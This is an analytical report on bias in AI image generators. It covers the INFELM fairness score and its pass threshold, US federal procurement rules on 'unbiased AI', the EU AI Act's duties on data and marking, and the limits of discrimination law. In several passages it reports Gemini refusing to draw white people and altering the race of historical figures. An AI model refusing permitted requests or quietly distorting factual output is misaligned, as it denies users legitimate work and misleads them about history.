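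They think target fairness is enough for exploring a problem or comparing models. Developers who claim that a product is fair, and bodies that certify it, should set the tolerance in advance and allow for chance and labelling errors. Otherwise any reduction in a gap can be counted as success.

Target fairness and threshold fairness are harder to distinguish in practice than by definition. Smith and colleagues list Naik and Nushi's audit under target fairness in one place and threshold fairness in another. They also write that Friedrich and colleagues did not use an acceptance band in their Fair Diffusion work, but that team did use one to decide which occupations counted as fair.

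One of their two clearest examples of a pass mark is a test from TikTok. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFELM*, ran nine generators on 246 prompts about work, wealth, education, crime, looks and behaviour, with 100 images per prompt. They adapted the four-fifths rule from US employment law, the same rule of thumb that Runway used. Their bias score is

*b* = (1/*Z*) Σ |*n*_g/*N* − *p*_g|

*N* is the number of images, *n*_g is the number showing group *g*, and *p*_g is that group's target share. *Z* is the largest value the sum can take, so *b* runs from 0 to 1. Jin and colleagues assume equal shares as the target and pass a generator if *b* is below 0.2.

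For two sexes, *Z* is 1 and the score is twice the distance between women's share and 50%, so that share must be between 40% and 60%. Runway's images, with 61% women, passed a one-sided rule but would score 0.22 and fail this one.

It is also looser than the four-fifths employment rule it adapts. Jin and colleagues allow each group to be 20% away from its target share, while the four-fifths rule compares the two groups with each other. At 40% women, the ratio of women to men is 0.67, but the four-fifths rule requires at least 0.8, or about 44% women.

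When there are more groups, a single overall score can hide the fact that one of them is nearly absent. Jin and colleagues sort skin into five tones, each with a target of 20%. Suppose one tone makes up 5% of the images and the others 23.75% each. The deviations add up to 0.30, *Z* is 1.6, and *b* is 0.19, which passes. But Jin and colleagues also give a rule for individual groups, which requires each tone to have a share of 16% to 24%. This generator fails that rule because 5% is far below the minimum. A pass mark for several groups should therefore apply to each group separately.

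None of the nine generators passed on either sex or skin tone, although Jin and colleagues write that "most" fall short. DALL-E 3 came closest on sex, with a score of 0.36, equivalent to a split of 68 to 32. Openjourney, a version of Stable Diffusion, had the best score for skin tone, 0.435. A pass mark can't help a buyer choose between products that all fail, but it does stop a seller from presenting a small improvement as fairness.

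Without a minimum sample size, passing would also depend partly on chance. A generator that draws men and women with equal probability will miss the band on about 6% of prompts if each is tested with 100 images, and on half of them if each is tested with 20. If 55% of the images show women, an auditor needs about 380 images for the usual 95% margin of error to fit inside the band.

*INFELM* also tests prompts that name an attribute, such as "a female lawyer", and requires at least 80% of the pictures to match. All nine generators passed for sex, with errors of at most 7%, but failed for skin tone, with errors of 49% to 75%. Jin and colleagues blame poor captions in the training data. The test itself may cause part of the error, since some prompts name a group such as "Asian", which doesn't specify a skin tone.

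This second test would have detected refusals to draw "a white veterinarian". But it covers only attributes stated in the prompt, so it would have missed the inaccurate pictures of the Founding Fathers. A generator that drew every group equally often in every picture of the past could pass both tests. The choice of prompts matters as much as the pass mark. Jin and colleagues call their method of choosing prompts "participatory co-design", but the partners they name come from industry, universities and specialist bodies. On Patel's scale, that is some way short of letting the people depicted decide.

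### What the US government requires of vendors

The US government has made factual accuracy a condition of its AI contracts, without setting a pass mark. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. The official text in the Federal Register, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), states that one major model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images, and that another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people while celebrating those of other groups. It names no company, but both complaints match what users reported about Gemini.

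The order tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate responses "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

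The order's first examples are pictures, but its rule covers only models that generate "natural-language responses", which excludes stand-alone image generators. A chatbot that rewrites prompts for an image model is a harder case, because the rule covers its language model but may not cover its pictures. The first principle is also hard to apply to images. A chatbot can write that nobody knows who served on a ship, but a picture of the crew has to show particular people, and the uncertainty could be acknowledged only in a caption.

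The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) directs agencies to require every vendor of a language model to supply an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, including system prompts, bias test results and any controls that a reseller has added. They can also ask which changes a vendor made to comply with any government other than the US federal government.

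Agencies buying image tools should use the guidance "where practicable" to decide which documents to request. For Gemini in 2024, requesting the hidden instructions and bias tests might have exposed the problem, but only if Google had tested the tool on historical prompts, which the guidance doesn't require. Free open-source models are exempt from the guidance's requirements, though agencies should still check them. The guidance lapses on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

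Later documents apply the principles unevenly. The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter issued in May, passed them on to the department's own buyers. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, took a different approach in October. Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and other technology companies had objected to its draft clause, including its wording on "unbiased AI principles", as Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

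According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the final clause dropped most of that wording, including the ban on partisan or ideological judgements. Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately, and they have seven days to report a material change that increases bias. The government keeps the right to test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time.

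The Pentagon kept both principles. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the department's memo of 20 October 2026 calls compliance mandatory and gives buyers template contract language for enforcing the principles.

| Document | Wording on ideology | Reach over image tools |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No manipulation in favour of "dogmas such as DEI" | Images serve as examples, but the rule covers language models |
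| Budget office guidance, December 2025 | The same, without "such as DEI" | Agencies request similar documents "where practicable" |
| GSA clause, in force from 19 October 2026 | No ban, but the government may test for ideological content | Products in which a language model is a material feature |
| Pentagon templates, 20 October 2026 | Both principles from the order | Written for purchases of language models |

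*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, gives the GSA's product list and reports that formal rulemaking will follow. The list includes chatbots that make pictures, but the duty to answer factually concerns the language model. A vendor could reasonably ask whether that duty extends to who appears in a picture.

### Protecting accuracy or imposing a view

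Supporters of the order can point to a real failure, in which users got false pictures of history they hadn't asked for because of a hidden instruction or training goal. Google admitted the mistake, and a government that uses AI for public information has good reason to avoid such a product. The order also leaves room for disagreement about values. Vendors can meet its transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt or other documents, and the order states that it is not meant to regulate private sales.

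Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, welcomes the policy's principles but thinks the guidance can't put them into practice, because it lets vendors assess themselves and asks agencies to revise existing contracts only where practicable. Hickok also accuses the government of ignoring its own standard by expanding its use of xAI's Grok, despite evidence that Grok had produced output questioning the Holocaust death toll. Independent tests and a public channel for complaints would address part of this criticism.

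The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, objects to the standard itself. It argued in August 2025 that the order pressures companies to fit their models to the administration's own ideology. The order's definition of DEI gives this argument some force, because it includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" without specifying what an unmanipulated picture of a CEO would show.

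For example, OpenAI's safety filters made DALL-E 2's output more male, so the company reweighted the remaining training images to undo the change. A literal reading would count this as manipulation of sexual representation, even though it only restored the balance of the original data. Leaving the distortion in place would not count as manipulation. The same reading would protect the almost entirely white output that Balestrio found on bare prompts, because nobody had tried to change it.

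The order can be read more narrowly. The definition appears in its statement of purpose, while the ban covers manipulation in favour of a dogma, which hardly seems to describe repairing a faulty filter. The budget office also left DEI out when it restated the principle. But a vendor that risks losing a contract may avoid any correction an official could question, and may not want to maintain a separate version for other customers.

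The two sides are partly arguing about different prompts. The case for accuracy is strong for the Founding Fathers, whatever one thinks about how groups should be represented. A prompt for "a CEO" has no single correct answer, so developers have to choose between matching each group's real share, showing groups equally and leaving the model's output uncorrected. A purchasing rule could require accuracy on prompts with a documented answer and disclosure of the target mix of people on the rest. The order's exception for judgements that users can readily see would fit such a rule.

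### The EU's duties on data and marking

The EU AI Act covers training data more fully, but mostly for systems other than image generators. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and to use data that sufficiently represent the people on whom the system will be used. This standard is descriptive, and its reference population depends on where the system operates.

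High-risk uses include recruitment, education, credit and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start of the duties on these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start in 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendment widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. An auditor may need data on race to find a racial skew, but European law restricts the use of such data.

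Article 10 could matter when someone trains a high-risk system on generated pictures, though it wouldn't change what an ordinary generator draws for "a CEO". In the audit by Wiegand and colleagues, Adobe's generator drew mostly white patients. The developer of a diagnostic system classed as high-risk would have trouble defending those images as representative training data.

A separate part of the Act applies directly to some image generators. Providers of general-purpose models, which include large text-to-image models under the European Commission's guidelines, must publish a summary of their training content. The Commission's template for the summary covers synthetic data, but the Act doesn't require providers to report the shares of men and women or of racial groups. A reader could therefore learn that a company had used synthetic images but not what they were meant to correct.

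The duty to mark pictures is broader. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems that came onto the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately, and older ones had until 2 December 2026. The Slovenian regulator AKOS points out in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the extra time didn't apply to other transparency duties, such as those for people who publish deepfakes.

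With that grace period over, a provider that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the Commission has published guidelines and that there is a voluntary code of practice on marking.

These marks could help developers separate generated pictures from photographs and so weaken the feedback loop between models. They will do little about unmarked generated pictures already online, and copying or editing can remove some kinds of mark. Article 50(2) also does not regulate who appears in the pictures, so a generator that draws only white men complies as long as it marks every picture.

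### Where discrimination law falls short

Hacker, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2024) explain in *Generative Discrimination* why discrimination law is poorly suited to a generator that never draws a female CEO. They distinguish demeaning or abusive output, which a court can judge from a single example, from unbalanced output, where each picture may be harmless but the pictures together cause harm. Their example of unbalanced output is a generator that mostly shows white men when users ask for people in important jobs.

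EU law recognises two main forms of discrimination, direct and indirect. Direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a characteristic such as sex or race. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people with such a characteristic at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification.

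Suppose a woman asks for twenty pictures of a CEO and gets twenty men. A man who typed the same prompt would have got the same result, so the company hasn't treated her less favourably as a customer. The women missing from the pictures aren't real people, so they can't sue. Real women may be harmed if such images influence hiring, but they would have to connect that harm to one generator among all the pictures an employer has seen.

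A claim of indirect discrimination looks more promising because courts accept statistics as evidence. The claimant still has to show a disadvantage in an area that the law covers, such as employment or access to services. The EU's 2004 directive on equal treatment of men and women in goods and services excludes the content of media and advertising. A court would also need a figure to compare the pictures with and, like a developer, would have to choose between each group's real share and equal shares for all groups.

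Gemini's reported refusals to draw white people come closer to a conventional discrimination case. Someone could show that the product fulfilled one request and refused another that differed only in the race it named. But the unequal treatment applies first to the subject of the picture, so a claimant would still have to argue that it also disadvantaged a real person.

Hacker and colleagues argue that companies that build and deploy generators should be liable for discriminatory output. They also want the EU to update its laws, including the AI Act, to require testing and auditing for bias. Audits suit this kind of harm because they examine many outputs together and don't need an individual victim. Legislators would still have to decide whether to set the target and tolerance themselves or let each company choose and defend its own.
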